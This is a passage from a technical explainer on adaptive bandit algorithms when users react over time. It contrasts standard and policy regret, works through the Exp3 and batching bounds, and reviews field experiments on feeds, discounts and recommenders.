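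Combining the estimates from all the groups, with more weight on the precise ones, can recover some of the lost precision. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, 2026) does this, then fits a decay curve to estimate the final effect. The method also tries to account for the value lost when users leave. A change that looks good at first and neutral later can still lower total value by driving users away.

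### Long-running holdout groups

A holdout group is a small share of users from whom a company withholds one change, or all its changes, for months or years. Facebook keeps one to measure the combined effect of many experiments over the longer term (Collis, *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*). Holdouts can reveal slow reactions that an ordinary test would miss. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical tests on those platforms last between three days and three months.

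A holdout measures the effect of memory mixed with the effect of the page itself, because the two groups still see different pages. If the difference between the groups grows in the second year, users may be slow to react, or the company may have kept improving the new version while the holdout stayed on the old one. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the new version can change even when nobody works on it, for example if it includes a contextual bandit that keeps learning from new data. To isolate memory, an operator can freeze the new version and, at the end of the experiment, give it to the holdout group too. Both groups then see the same page, as in the comparison Google used.

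A company that chooses once between A and B and then leaves the page alone probably gains little from measuring for longer. Netflix looked back at 200 A/B tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft found no test in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, and most of the experts agreed that such reversals are rare. These findings are less reassuring for someone running a bandit, which keeps switching versions. The people in these comparisons had the same version throughout, so the results don't show the effect of breaking a habit and building it up again.

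### Why the bandit's own logs are a poor substitute

Measuring users' reactions requires a separate test, even though a bandit already shows different users different things, because the algorithm chooses what to show based on the results so far. Suppose it shows B on 10% of visits in November and, because B is doing well, on 90% in late December. If B's clicks rise, users may have got used to it, or they may click more at Christmas. A contextual bandit adds another problem because it shows B mostly to people it expects to like B. The users with the most experience of B are then those who already liked it, so a plot of clicks against experience would slope upwards even if experience had no effect.

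If the log records the probability of every choice, an operator can correct for some of this by giving rare histories more weight, as Exp3 does when it divides a loss by the probability of the action. But an action with a probability of 0.1 comes up four times in a row only once in 10,000 sequences, so the estimate may depend on a few users. An algorithm that has stopped choosing B produces no such sequences.

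Users also influence one another. If people who got a discount tell friends who didn't, both groups start to wait for discounts and the difference between them shrinks. The log would then show little reaction even though users are reacting strongly. The designs described so far have this weakness, and Sadeghi and colleagues list social networks among the known limits of their methods. The remedy is to randomise whole cities, or periods of time as in a switchback experiment, but this leaves far fewer units to compare.

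A better method is to exclude a small random group of users from the bandit. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes work with a large American home decor retailer that emails its customers a personal discount of 10% to 20% every day. An algorithm picked the discount for most customers, but a small group got a random one each day. People in that group were less likely to buy if they had recently had a good offer, and the best discount of the past few days predicted purchases better than the average discount did. Because these discounts were random, differences in customers' enthusiasm can't explain the pattern.

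Drawing each user's layout at random every day works well only if users have short memories. With two equally likely layouts, the chance that a user gets layout B 14 days in a row is about 1 in 16,000. Detecting a habit that takes two weeks to form therefore requires keeping some users on one layout for several weeks.

A personalised system can also have memory, as an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign of clips in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped the boost for each user once they had received one. About 18% of the 100,000 sampled users with the boost received a clip, compared with 2% of the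 100,000 without it.

The campaign backfired. Late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher than in the other group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed about 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the boost ended, then showed no detectable difference. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute most of this effect to the recommender, although both groups were officially back on the same system by then and the effect looks like user memory lasting at least eight weeks. In their account, viewers had responded well to the celebrities, and the system learned from this and went on choosing different videos for them. The lasting change in the mix of recommended topics supports this account. The individual topics fit it less well, because the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.58% higher in the following weeks, while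 the share of videos about games was 3.89% higher. Some viewers may also have come to like staying up late.

The bandit's operator should respond differently depending on which explanation is correct. If the users have changed, the adversary has a long memory and the operator needs a larger m. If only the recommender has changed, its engineers can retrain it without the campaign data. To tell which has changed, the operator would have to show both groups the same videos for a while, or freeze what the recommender has learned about them.

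### Feeds on X, Facebook and Instagram

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether a feed changes its readers. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. About three quarters of the participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

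Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party allegiance nor affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one) changed.

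Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimated change in the same set of political views was 0.02 standard deviations, and it was not in the direction that would undo the algorithm's presumed earlier effect. A reversal of 0.12 would have been hard to miss, because about 3,760 people had started on the algorithmic feed, compared with 1,206 on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed still sees posts from these accounts. Part of the memory is therefore the list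 of followed accounts that X stores, and this part lasts until the user edits the list.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The evidence for persistence comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Those on the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and they used X more. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways no survey recorded, such as how much control they like to have. Most participants' compliance was only self-reported. One could measure the memory properly by taking users from the chronological feed, giving half of them the algorithm for seven weeks, returning everyone to the chronological feed and surveying them for another year.

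In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users engaged less and saw substantially different political content, but that the change had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

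Gauthier and colleagues got a similar result when they switched the algorithm off, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The Meta study never switched an algorithm on for people who had been without one. If a feed has already changed its users and the change lasts, removing the feed will show no effect, and an operator who runs only that test will wrongly conclude that users don't react. But Facebook's algorithm may really have had no political effect in 2020. The owners, users and content differed between the two studies, and only a test at Meta that switches the algorithm on would settle the matter.

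Affective polarization can change too, and within ten days, at least when the change to the feed targets it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.

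### Discounts at Alibaba

The largest experiment on prices, reported in *The long-term and spillover effects of price promotions on retailing platforms* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020), involved 11,000 retailers and more than 100 million customers of the Chinese platform Alibaba. It ran from 12 March to 11 April 2016, according to *Olin study* (Greenbaum, 2019). Customers qualified if a product had been in their shopping cart for more than 24 hours, and a random group of them got a discount on it. Sales of the promoted products doubled on the day of the promotion.

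The researchers then followed both groups for another month. Customers who had been offered discounts looked at more products each day and were more likely to buy something. They also put a larger share of the products they viewed into their carts, possibly hoping for another discount, and paid slightly less for what they bought.

These later effects were small. UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, which summarises the 2018 working paper, reports increases of 0.53% in products viewed and 0.41% in the share put into carts, and a 0.02% decrease in prices paid. An operator might reasonably ignore these effects after one month of discounts. But a pricing bandit may offer discounts all year, and the experiment does not show whether bargain-hunting would then level off or keep growing.

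The customers' new habits also affected sellers who had never offered a discount. If one of those sellers runs a pricing bandit, the bandit's environment drifts because of what other shops did, not because of the prices it set. The platform as a whole did cause the change, so a bandit that set prices for all of Alibaba would face an adaptive adversary.

### Which reactions fade

Clicks that come from curiosity or confusion seem to fade within days or weeks. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that such effects are common, and one platform discards the first few days of every test. Sometimes only part of the effect goes away. In a Pinterest test of badges that ran for over a year, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

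Reactions to advertising and ranking build up more slowly. When the music service Pandora changed its number of ads, the effects could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months. On social media, a change in ranking takes around a month to reach half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the rest of the effect follows an exponential curve, as it did for Google's ads, it reaches 90% of its final size after about 100 days and 99% after about 200. An operator with daily rounds would therefore need an m of 100 or more, and a year contains fewer than four periods of that length.

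Slow reactions sometimes reverse a test's result. Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by the third month. A bandit that used only the first few weeks of data would have chosen the worse option in both cases.

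Some reactions may last after their cause is gone. Followed accounts are the best-documented candidate, and customers who leave for good are the most worrying, because the usual guarantees fail when effects are permanent. There is little evidence on how long such reactions last. Most long tests keep the treatment running, so they show how a reaction builds up but little about how it fades. The Alibaba researchers stopped after a month and Luo and colleagues after eight weeks, too soon to tell a slow decline from a permanent change. Companies also tend to end obviously bad tests early, so there is the least long-run data on the changes most likely to drive people away.

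## What a regret guarantee promises when users react

Standard regret judges a rejected layout on the history the algorithm produced, while policy regret judges it on the history the layout would have produced itself. With the loss functions fₜ from earlier, the formulas are:

Standard regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y, y)

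Both formulas start with the algorithm's total loss and subtract the lowest total ("min") for any single layout y. They differ in how they calculate the total for y. In standard regret, the algorithm's own actions fill every place except the last in each loss term, so each term is the loss from showing y in that round only, after the history the algorithm actually produced. In policy regret, y fills every place, so the total is what the site would have lost by showing y from the start. If the algorithm picks at random, both regrets are averages over its random draws.

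If users don't react, fₜ depends only on its last argument, and the formulas give the same number. Arora and colleagues introduced the name "policy regret" in 2012, but information theorists had bounded the same quantity ten years earlier for learners with full feedback.

### Both regrets for the layout example

These are the made-up site's nine rounds from before (A costs 0.4, and B costs 0.2 after three rounds of B and 0.6 otherwise), with both ways of judging B:

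| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout shown | A | B | B | B | B | B | A | B | B | |
| Loss | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| B in this round only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| B from the start | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Layout A's loss would have been 3.6 by either method. The best fixed layout is therefore A under standard regret, which is 0.6, but B under policy regret, which is 1.2.

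Now suppose the site shows A in all T rounds and loses 0.4T. After a history of only A, showing B in any single round would have lost 0.6, so A is the best layout by the standard formula and the standard regret is 0. But if the site had shown B from the start, it would have lost 0.6 in each of the first three rounds and 0.2 in each later round, for a total of 0.2T + 1.2. For any T above 6, the policy regret of always showing A is therefore 0.2T − 1.2. With T = 1,000, the site loses 400 instead of 201.2, a policy regret of 198.8.

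Always showing B also has a standard regret of 0 once T reaches 6, because a single round of A would have had a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.2. So standard regret is 0 both for the best layout and for one that loses almost twice as much.

### Why a bandit algorithm drops layout B

Exp3 starts by showing each of the two layouts half the time. Only one in eight showings of B follows three straight rounds of B, so B's average loss is 0.55, compared with 0.4 for A. Exp3 then shows B less often, which makes runs of B rarer and raises B's average loss further.

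If the algorithm shows B with probability p in every round, B's average loss is 0.6 − 0.4p³, which is below 0.4 only if p is above about 0.79. An algorithm that starts at p = 0.5 is extremely unlikely to get there. Once p has fallen to 0.1, B's average loss is 0.5996 and the data contain almost no evidence that B can ever be good.

Each recorded loss is a correct estimate of B's loss in that round, given the rounds before it. But this is the wrong quantity to estimate, so more traffic doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate more precise.

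Trial-then-commit may do better than Exp3 in this case. If it tries B for ten rounds in a row, B's average loss is 0.32 and the method commits to B. If it alternates between A and B during the trial, B's average loss is 0.6 and it commits to A. In ordinary bandit theory the order of the trials makes no difference.

### An impossible benchmark

Arora and colleagues object that the standard benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which users see the benchmark's layouts but react to the ones the site actually showed. In the row "B in this round only", for example, the loss in round 8 is as high as 0.6 only because the site showed A in round 7. But the row also has B in round 7, so no site could record that sequence of losses.

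Arora and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can reduce its standard regret either by lowering its own loss or by raising the losses of the alternatives. In the second case, they write, it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose one layout opens with an advertisement so annoying that nobody clicks on anything the next day, whatever the site shows. A site that uses this layout every day for a year loses 1 on every day after the first. Switching to another layout on any of those days would also have lost 1 that day, so the standard regret for the year is at most 1. Showing layout A all year would have lost only 146, so the policy regret is at least 218.

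Nobody would build such an algorithm on purpose, but in the layout example Exp3 makes B look bad without being designed to. It shows A nearly all the time, which keeps B's loss at 0.6.

Bandit data alone cannot show how users would have reacted to a different policy. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026), which studies systems that adapt their text, their parameters or both, distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Counterfactual feedback gives the loss each candidate would have incurred on the history it would have produced if the system had used it throughout, while deployment feedback gives only the loss the system actually incurred. For a learner with only deployment feedback, the paper's bound on policy regret includes a term for the environment's reaction, which can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T if nothing limits that reaction.

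A website can get something close to counterfactual feedback if its users react only to the pages they have seen themselves. It can keep a small random group of users on layout B from the start and compare their average loss with that of the users whose layouts the bandit chooses. The difference estimates the policy regret per round against B. Fresh one-day groups like Google's would also estimate the standard benchmark. If the bandit has settled on A, the gap between the one-day groups and the permanent group is the benefit of habit, which standard regret leaves out. Every layout needs its own permanent group, so this method works for five layouts but would be hard to use with five thousand articles.

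### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

In the layout example, always showing B has no regret of either kind, but doing well by both measures is sometimes impossible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some environments, every sequence of actions with sublinear standard regret has linear policy regret, and vice versa.

Their construction counts gains instead of losses, and the gain depends on the current action and the two before it. It could describe a made-up shop that chooses each day between its normal price and a sale:

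- After two days at the normal price, a sale earns 1, because customers rush to buy.
- After two days at the normal price, a third day at that price earns 1/2.
- In all other cases the shop earns 0. Customers have stocked up at a recent sale or, on the first two days, have not yet found the shop.

Over 1,000 days, three simple plans give these results:

| Plan | Earnings | Best single-day alternative, summed | Standard regret | Policy regret |
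|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal price every day | 499 | 998 | 499 | 0 |
| Sale every third day | 333 | 333 | 0 | 166 |
| Sale every day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 499 |

A shop that always charges the normal price earns 1/2 on each of the last 998 days. A sale on any one of those days would have earned 1, so the standard benchmark is 998. But no plan can earn 998, and a shop that held a sale every day would earn nothing. Holding a sale every third day eliminates the standard regret but earns a third less than always charging the normal price.

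No plan can keep both standard regret and policy regret low. Let h be the number of days on which the shop earns 1/2, and s the number on which it earns 1. A sale would have earned another 1/2 on each of the h days, so the standard regret is at least h/2. Each successful sale is followed by two days without earnings, so 3s + h is at most T. The total earnings, s + h/2, are therefore at most T/3 + h/6. Always charging the normal price would earn about T/2, so the policy regret is at least about (T − h)/6. Low standard regret requires a small h, which makes the policy regret at least about T/6.

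The paper makes two mistakes. Its main text states the rule so that a run of either action earns a reward, which makes the theorem false. Under that rule, repeating the sequence A, A, B, B earns 499 in 1,000 rounds and has no regret of either kind. The proof in the appendix instead rewards only runs of one action, as in the shop example, but it wrongly concludes that any sequence with low standard regret earns almost nothing. A sale every third day has low standard regret and earns 333. The theorem is still true under the appendix's rule, as the count above shows.

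Real customers rarely stop buying for two days after a sale, but the conflict only requires that a sale takes more from later days than it adds on the day. This may well be true of some products that people can store, such as washing powder. At Alibaba, the after-effects of a month of discounts were well under 1%, so the conflict there was probably small. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also doubt that environments with this conflict are common in practice, and they prove that it disappears in certain games between two self-interested learners.

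### Slivkins's defence of standard regret

Slivkins accepts that guarantees of this kind "are not always satisfactory" but gives four reasons to prove them anyway.

Standard regret is meaningful when the algorithm's actions hardly affect the total loss of the best action. Suppose the algorithm's past choices can change the loss of the best fixed action by at most ε in any round. Over T rounds, the benchmarks for standard and policy regret then differ by at most εT, so policy regret is at most the standard regret against that action plus εT.

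For the made-up layouts, ε is 0.4 and the result is useless. The result should be more useful for a page whose visitors mostly arrive from a search engine and don't come back, as may be true of many of Target's web visitors. On a news site, ε is probably tiny when choosing between two articles that will both be gone by the evening, but not when choosing which topics to put first all year. For prices, ε depends on whether customers return, because someone who buys one app and leaves cannot react to next month's price.

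Even a small ε matters over enough rounds. For Exp3 with K actions facing an adaptive adversary, Arora and colleagues use a standard-regret bound of √(7TK ln K). With two actions and a year of daily rounds, the bound is about 60, and an ε of 0.005 adds less than 2. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 3,100 and the same ε can add as much as 5,000, because the reaction term grows with T while the bound grows only with √T.

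Slivkins also values these guarantees because they help prove other results. He builds Exp3 from Hedge, an algorithm for full feedback, by feeding Hedge the recorded losses that Exp3 computes. Those losses depend on the current probabilities, which depend on earlier picks. Hedge therefore faces an adaptive adversary even if users never react, and the proof needs a bound that covers this case. The argument is sound and applies equally to layouts, news and prices, but it doesn't depend on how users behave, so it gives an operator no reason to judge a live system by standard regret.

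Another use is in game theory, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi name as the main motivation for studying regret against adaptive adversaries. If all players in a repeated game have low standard regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action while the others played as before. This may matter to a site that sets reserve prices for professional bidders, but visitors getting used to a layout and most newspaper readers aren't playing a game in this sense.

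The last reason is that such bounds often follow from the analysis of oblivious adversaries with very little extra work. That explains why they are so common in the literature, but it doesn't make them any more relevant to a website. The extra work can also go wrong, as it did with Exp3.

### What Exp3's bound covers

Papers often state that Exp3 or a variant of it has regret of order √T against adaptive adversaries. These results concern standard regret, so they are consistent with the proof by Arora and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that the √T results "can be easily misunderstood". On the made-up site, Exp3 can settle on layout A, keep its standard regret within the bound and still have a policy regret of roughly 0.2T.

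In *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Dani and Hayes (2006) asked how much more standard regret an adaptive adversary can force than an oblivious one. With two actions and two rounds, the worst case is 2/3 for an adaptive adversary and 1/2 for an oblivious one. For longer games, they prove that the two differ by at most a constant factor. By contrast, the lowest worst-case policy regret that an algorithm can guarantee rises from order √T to order T when the adversary can react without limit. The reactions must therefore harm whoever runs the algorithm in a way that standard regret barely measures.

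Dani and Hayes also found that the regret bound originally claimed for Exp3 was slightly too strong. The √T bound holds for the average regret against any one action named in advance, but not for the average regret against whichever action turns out best in each run. Suppose that in half of all runs an algorithm ends up 100 behind action A and 100 ahead of action B, and in the other half it is the reverse. Its average regret against each action is 0, but in every run it is 100 behind the better one. This can't happen with an oblivious adversary, which fixes its losses in advance, because the best action is then the same in every run. With an adaptive adversary, the algorithm's early random picks may decide which action turns out best.

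Dani and Hayes construct an adaptive adversary that forces Exp3's regret by the stricter measure up to order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. Their algorithm, Accounts, limits this regret to about √T, and Slivkins mentions a variant of Exp3, EXP3.P.1, with a similar guarantee. These guarantees still concern standard regret, so they don't ensure that any of these algorithms will find layout B.

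### Questions to ask of a published guarantee

The word "regret" does not reliably show which kind of regret a guarantee bounds. Most papers use it for standard regret, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use it for policy regret. It is safer to check the sum after the minus sign. If the algorithm's own past actions appear there, the bound is on standard regret. When no formula is given, a sublinear bound against every adaptive adversary, with no limit on the adversary's memory, must be on standard regret, because no such bound holds for policy regret. For example, *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) claims sublinear regret "under the adaptive adversary" relative to the best arm in hindsight, which is standard regret.

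The benchmark is usually the best fixed action, so a guarantee doesn't cover plans that alternate between actions. Definitions differ even for a fixed choice. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* evaluates a fixed policy by the response it gets once the adversary has settled. In the layout example, that would give B a loss of 200 over 1,000 rounds instead of 201.2, because it leaves out the extra loss in the three rounds when users are getting used to B.

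Some benchmarks are much broader. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a language-model agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks with complete alternative procedures. Each alternative builds up its own notes within a resource budget, and it can't use a note merely because the agent under test wrote it. This is a form of policy regret in which part of the system's memory is its own. The guarantee depends on conditions such as several kinds of error growing more slowly than the number of tasks. A computer has checked that the result follows from the conditions, but the operator still has to find out whether a given agent meets them.

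Arora, Dinitz and colleagues use a version of policy regret that assumes a memory of m rounds. It replaces only the last m actions, including the current one, and keeps the algorithm's own history before that. With m = 1 this is standard regret. For a site that always shows A, the regret is 0 for m = 1, 2 and 3, but 0.2T − 1.2 for m = 4, when the replaced stretch becomes long enough for B to become a habit. An operator who underestimates the memory by one round would therefore find no regret.

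If a round is one page view, the memory length m must also be counted in page views. When users react over weeks, m may be so large that a bound that looks good for a million page views guarantees very little.

At what T does the bound drop below T? No algorithm can have a regret above T, so a bound above T promises nothing. For two layouts, Exp3's standard-regret bound of √(7TK ln K) drops below T after ten rounds. For policy regret, Arora and colleagues give a version of Exp3 that holds each layout for a batch of consecutive rounds. Its bound, leaving out smaller terms, is

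(m + 1) × (7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

This bound is below T only if T is greater than (m + 1)³ × 7K ln K. With two layouts and a memory of 3, that takes about 620 rounds. With a memory of 14 days, it takes about 32,750 days, or 90 years. The formula assumes that the operator doesn't know m when choosing the batch length. If the operator knows m and chooses the length to suit it, the general theorem behind the formula gives a bound that drops below T after about 1,050 days for the same 14-day memory.

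Even a bound below T may be too weak to be useful. For the made-up site with T = 1,000, the formula gives a bound of about 850, or about 600 with the best batch length for a memory of 3. An algorithm that never shows layout B has a policy regret of 198.8, so it would satisfy both bounds.

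## What can be guaranteed when reactions are permanent and when they fade

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if users may react forever to a single early choice. When every reaction fades within m rounds, Exp3 can guarantee policy regret of order T^(2/3), provided it repeats each action for a block of rounds before updating.

### A first choice that nobody can undo

Arora and colleagues prove the negative result with an environment in which only the first action matters. Take any algorithm, and let y be the action it is most likely to pick in round 1. All losses in round 1 are 0. From round 2 onwards,

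fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) = 1 if x₁ = y, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the algorithm chooses y first with probability p. Its expected loss is p(T − 1), while a site that showed any other action from the start would have lost nothing, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1). If y is the most likely first choice among K actions, p is at least 1/K. The regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/K, which grows in proportion to T.

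Nothing the algorithm does after round 1 changes this result. Seeing the losses of all the actions wouldn't help, because they are equal from round 2 on. For the same reason, the standard regret is 0. The environment also doesn't have to be designed for a particular algorithm. If it picks y uniformly at random, every algorithm loses (T − 1)/K on average. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction for games with states, and notes that the learner could do better only by going back in time.

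The argument also works for permanent effects much smaller than a loss of 1 in every later round. Suppose the wrong first choice adds 0.01 to every later loss because a few customers leave for good. With two layouts, policy regret is then at least 0.005 × (T − 1), or about 5,000 after a million rounds. This exceeds Exp3's standard-regret bound of about 3,100 for the same number of layouts and rounds.

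When users' reactions to a change could be permanent, an operator can't rely on a bandit algorithm to try everything and correct its mistakes later. If a site restores its old layout, customers who closed their accounts over the new one won't see it. Restoring an old feed may likewise leave people following the accounts the new one led them to.

The theorem assumes a single sequence of actions, but a website has many users. If users react only to the pages they have seen themselves, the operator can first show the new layout to a random 1% of them, so that a permanent mistake affects only that 1%. The theorem still applies to the people in the test, but the operator can use their reactions to decide whether to show the layout to everyone else. This protection fails if users influence one another or if the damage appears only after the test ends.

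### Judging the algorithm from the present history

When mistakes can't be undone, one response is to change the benchmark. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, suggest measuring the learner against the best long-run result still attainable after the history so far. If a redesign has driven away a tenth of the customers, the benchmark becomes what the best layout would earn from the rest.

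Arora, Dinitz and colleagues use a version of policy regret that replaces only the last m actions, and it has a similar effect. In the first-choice environment, the benchmark can change the first action only during the first m rounds, so the regret is at most m − 1 instead of growing with T.

This benchmark is sensible for judging what an algorithm does from now on, but poor for judging whether it should have been running at all. Suppose a pricing algorithm drives away 1% of a shop's customers every month. If the benchmark always starts from the customers who are left, the algorithm can look close to optimal even as the shop keeps losing customers. An operator using this benchmark should also track the number of customers, preferably by comparison with a holdout group.

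### Environments that allow recovery

The other response is to keep the benchmark and ask which environments make learning possible. Ryabko and Hutter describe two conditions, both in terms of the average reward over an unlimited number of rounds.

An environment is recoverable if, after any finite series of actions, it is still possible to reach the best attainable average reward. For any countable set of recoverable environments, there is provably one algorithm whose average reward, in every environment in the set, comes arbitrarily close to the best attainable average infinitely often. This guarantee is weak because the average may fall in between.

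For the average to settle at the best value, recovery must also be fast. Ryabko and Hutter compare someone who has acted optimally from the start with someone who learns exactly how the environment works only after taking k possibly bad actions. In a value-stable environment, the second person can catch up except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. A loss of √k would qualify, because it is 10% of k after 100 rounds and 1% after 10,000, but a loss of k/10 would not, because it is always 10% of k.

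Given a numbered list of value-stable environments, their algorithm treats one as the true environment. Occasionally it tests another in which the average reward would be higher, and it discards whichever of the two the results contradict. In the long run, it does as well as someone who knew the true environment. But Arora and colleagues point out that the algorithm is intractable, and its guarantee gives no figure for any finite number of rounds, so an operator with a year of data can't calculate anything from it.

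Arora and colleagues also discuss *Combining Expert Advice in Reactive Environments* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2006), which assumes that the learner can estimate the true value of any fixed action, at any point, by repeating it for long enough. On the made-up site where layout B has a loss of 0.2 once users are used to it, four rounds of B reveal that loss, whatever came before. In the first-choice environment, repeating an action never reveals what would have followed the other first choice. The 2006 paper doesn't measure regret, so its results are hard to compare with later ones.

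A memory of m rounds also ensures recovery. Once the learner has played one action for m rounds, earlier actions no longer matter, so a mistake can affect at most m further rounds. This assumption leads to a practical algorithm with a bound for finite T.

### Holding each action for a batch

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues needs only a standard bandit algorithm, such as Exp3, and a loop around it:

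1. Choose a batch length τ (tau) greater than m, and divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds.
2. At the start of each batch, let Exp3 pick an action.
3. Take that action in every round of the batch, without updating Exp3.
4. At the end of the batch, give Exp3 the average loss, as if the whole batch had been one round.

On the made-up site, when a 30-round batch of B follows a batch of A, B's loss is 0.6 for the first three rounds and 0.2 for the other 27, an average of 0.24. Exp3 mostly recorded a loss of 0.6 for B without batches, but now it records an average of 0.24, against 0.4 for A, so it shifts towards B.

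Let R(J) be Exp3's bound on standard regret over J rounds. Arora and colleagues prove that with batches, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The proof connects the two benchmarks from the previous section. Let L be the algorithm's total loss over the J complete batches, and let y be any fixed action. For each batch, take the loss if y had replaced the algorithm's action in that batch alone, after the actual history up to that point. Let S be the sum of these losses. Let P be the total loss if the site had shown y from the start.

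- Exp3 treats a batch as a round and sees average losses, so its own guarantee is that L/τ − S/τ is at most R(J). Multiplying by τ gives L − S ≤ τR(J).
- From round m + 1 of a batch onwards, the present action and the m before it are all y in both S and P. The older actions have no effect, so the losses are equal. In the first m rounds of the batch, they can differ by at most 1 each. Hence S − P ≤ mJ.
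- Fewer than τ rounds remain after the last complete batch, and they add less than τ to the regret.

Adding the three lines, and using the fact that J is at most T/τ, gives the bound.

The first line requires Exp3's guarantee to hold even though a batch's average loss depends on the previous batch. Exp3 therefore still faces an adaptive adversary, but one with a memory of only one batch, which its standard-regret bound covers. So standard regret, though not very informative about a live site when each round is judged separately, becomes useful once the rounds are long enough for users to adjust.

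### Why the regret is of order T^(2/3)

For Exp3 with K actions, R(J) is C√J, where C = √(7K ln K). Ignoring the final τ, the bound becomes

C√(Tτ) + Tm/τ.

The first term is the regret from learning from fewer decisions, which grows with the batch length τ. The second is the regret from users' reactions at the start of each batch, which shrinks as τ grows. If τ is proportional to T^(1/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3).

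An operator who doesn't know m can use the default length from the paper, τ = C^(−2/3) T^(1/3), which gives the bound from the previous section, (m + 1)C^(2/3) T^(2/3). An operator who knows m can minimise the sum instead. Setting its derivative to zero gives

τ = (2m/C)^(2/3) T^(1/3),

and the bound is then about 1.9 × m^(1/3) C^(2/3) T^(2/3). The factor m + 1 has become 1.9 times the cube root of m, so the benefit of knowing m increases with the memory.

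Here are the results for four layouts, a million rounds and a memory of 10:

| Batch length | Decisions by Exp3 | Learning term | Reaction term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (just above m) | 91,000 | 20,700 | 909,100 | 929,800 |
| 29.5 (default) | 34,000 | 33,900 | 338,600 | 372,500 |
| 218 (tuned to m) | 4,600 | 92,000 | 45,900 | 138,100 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 278,600 | 5,000 | 285,600 |

At the best batch length, the learning term is twice the reaction term. Batches that are nine times too long do less harm here than the default, which is about seven times too short, so an operator who is unsure of m should probably err toward longer batches.

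Even the tuned bound is 0.138 per round, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls only with the cube root of T, so reducing it to 0.0138 would take a billion rounds.

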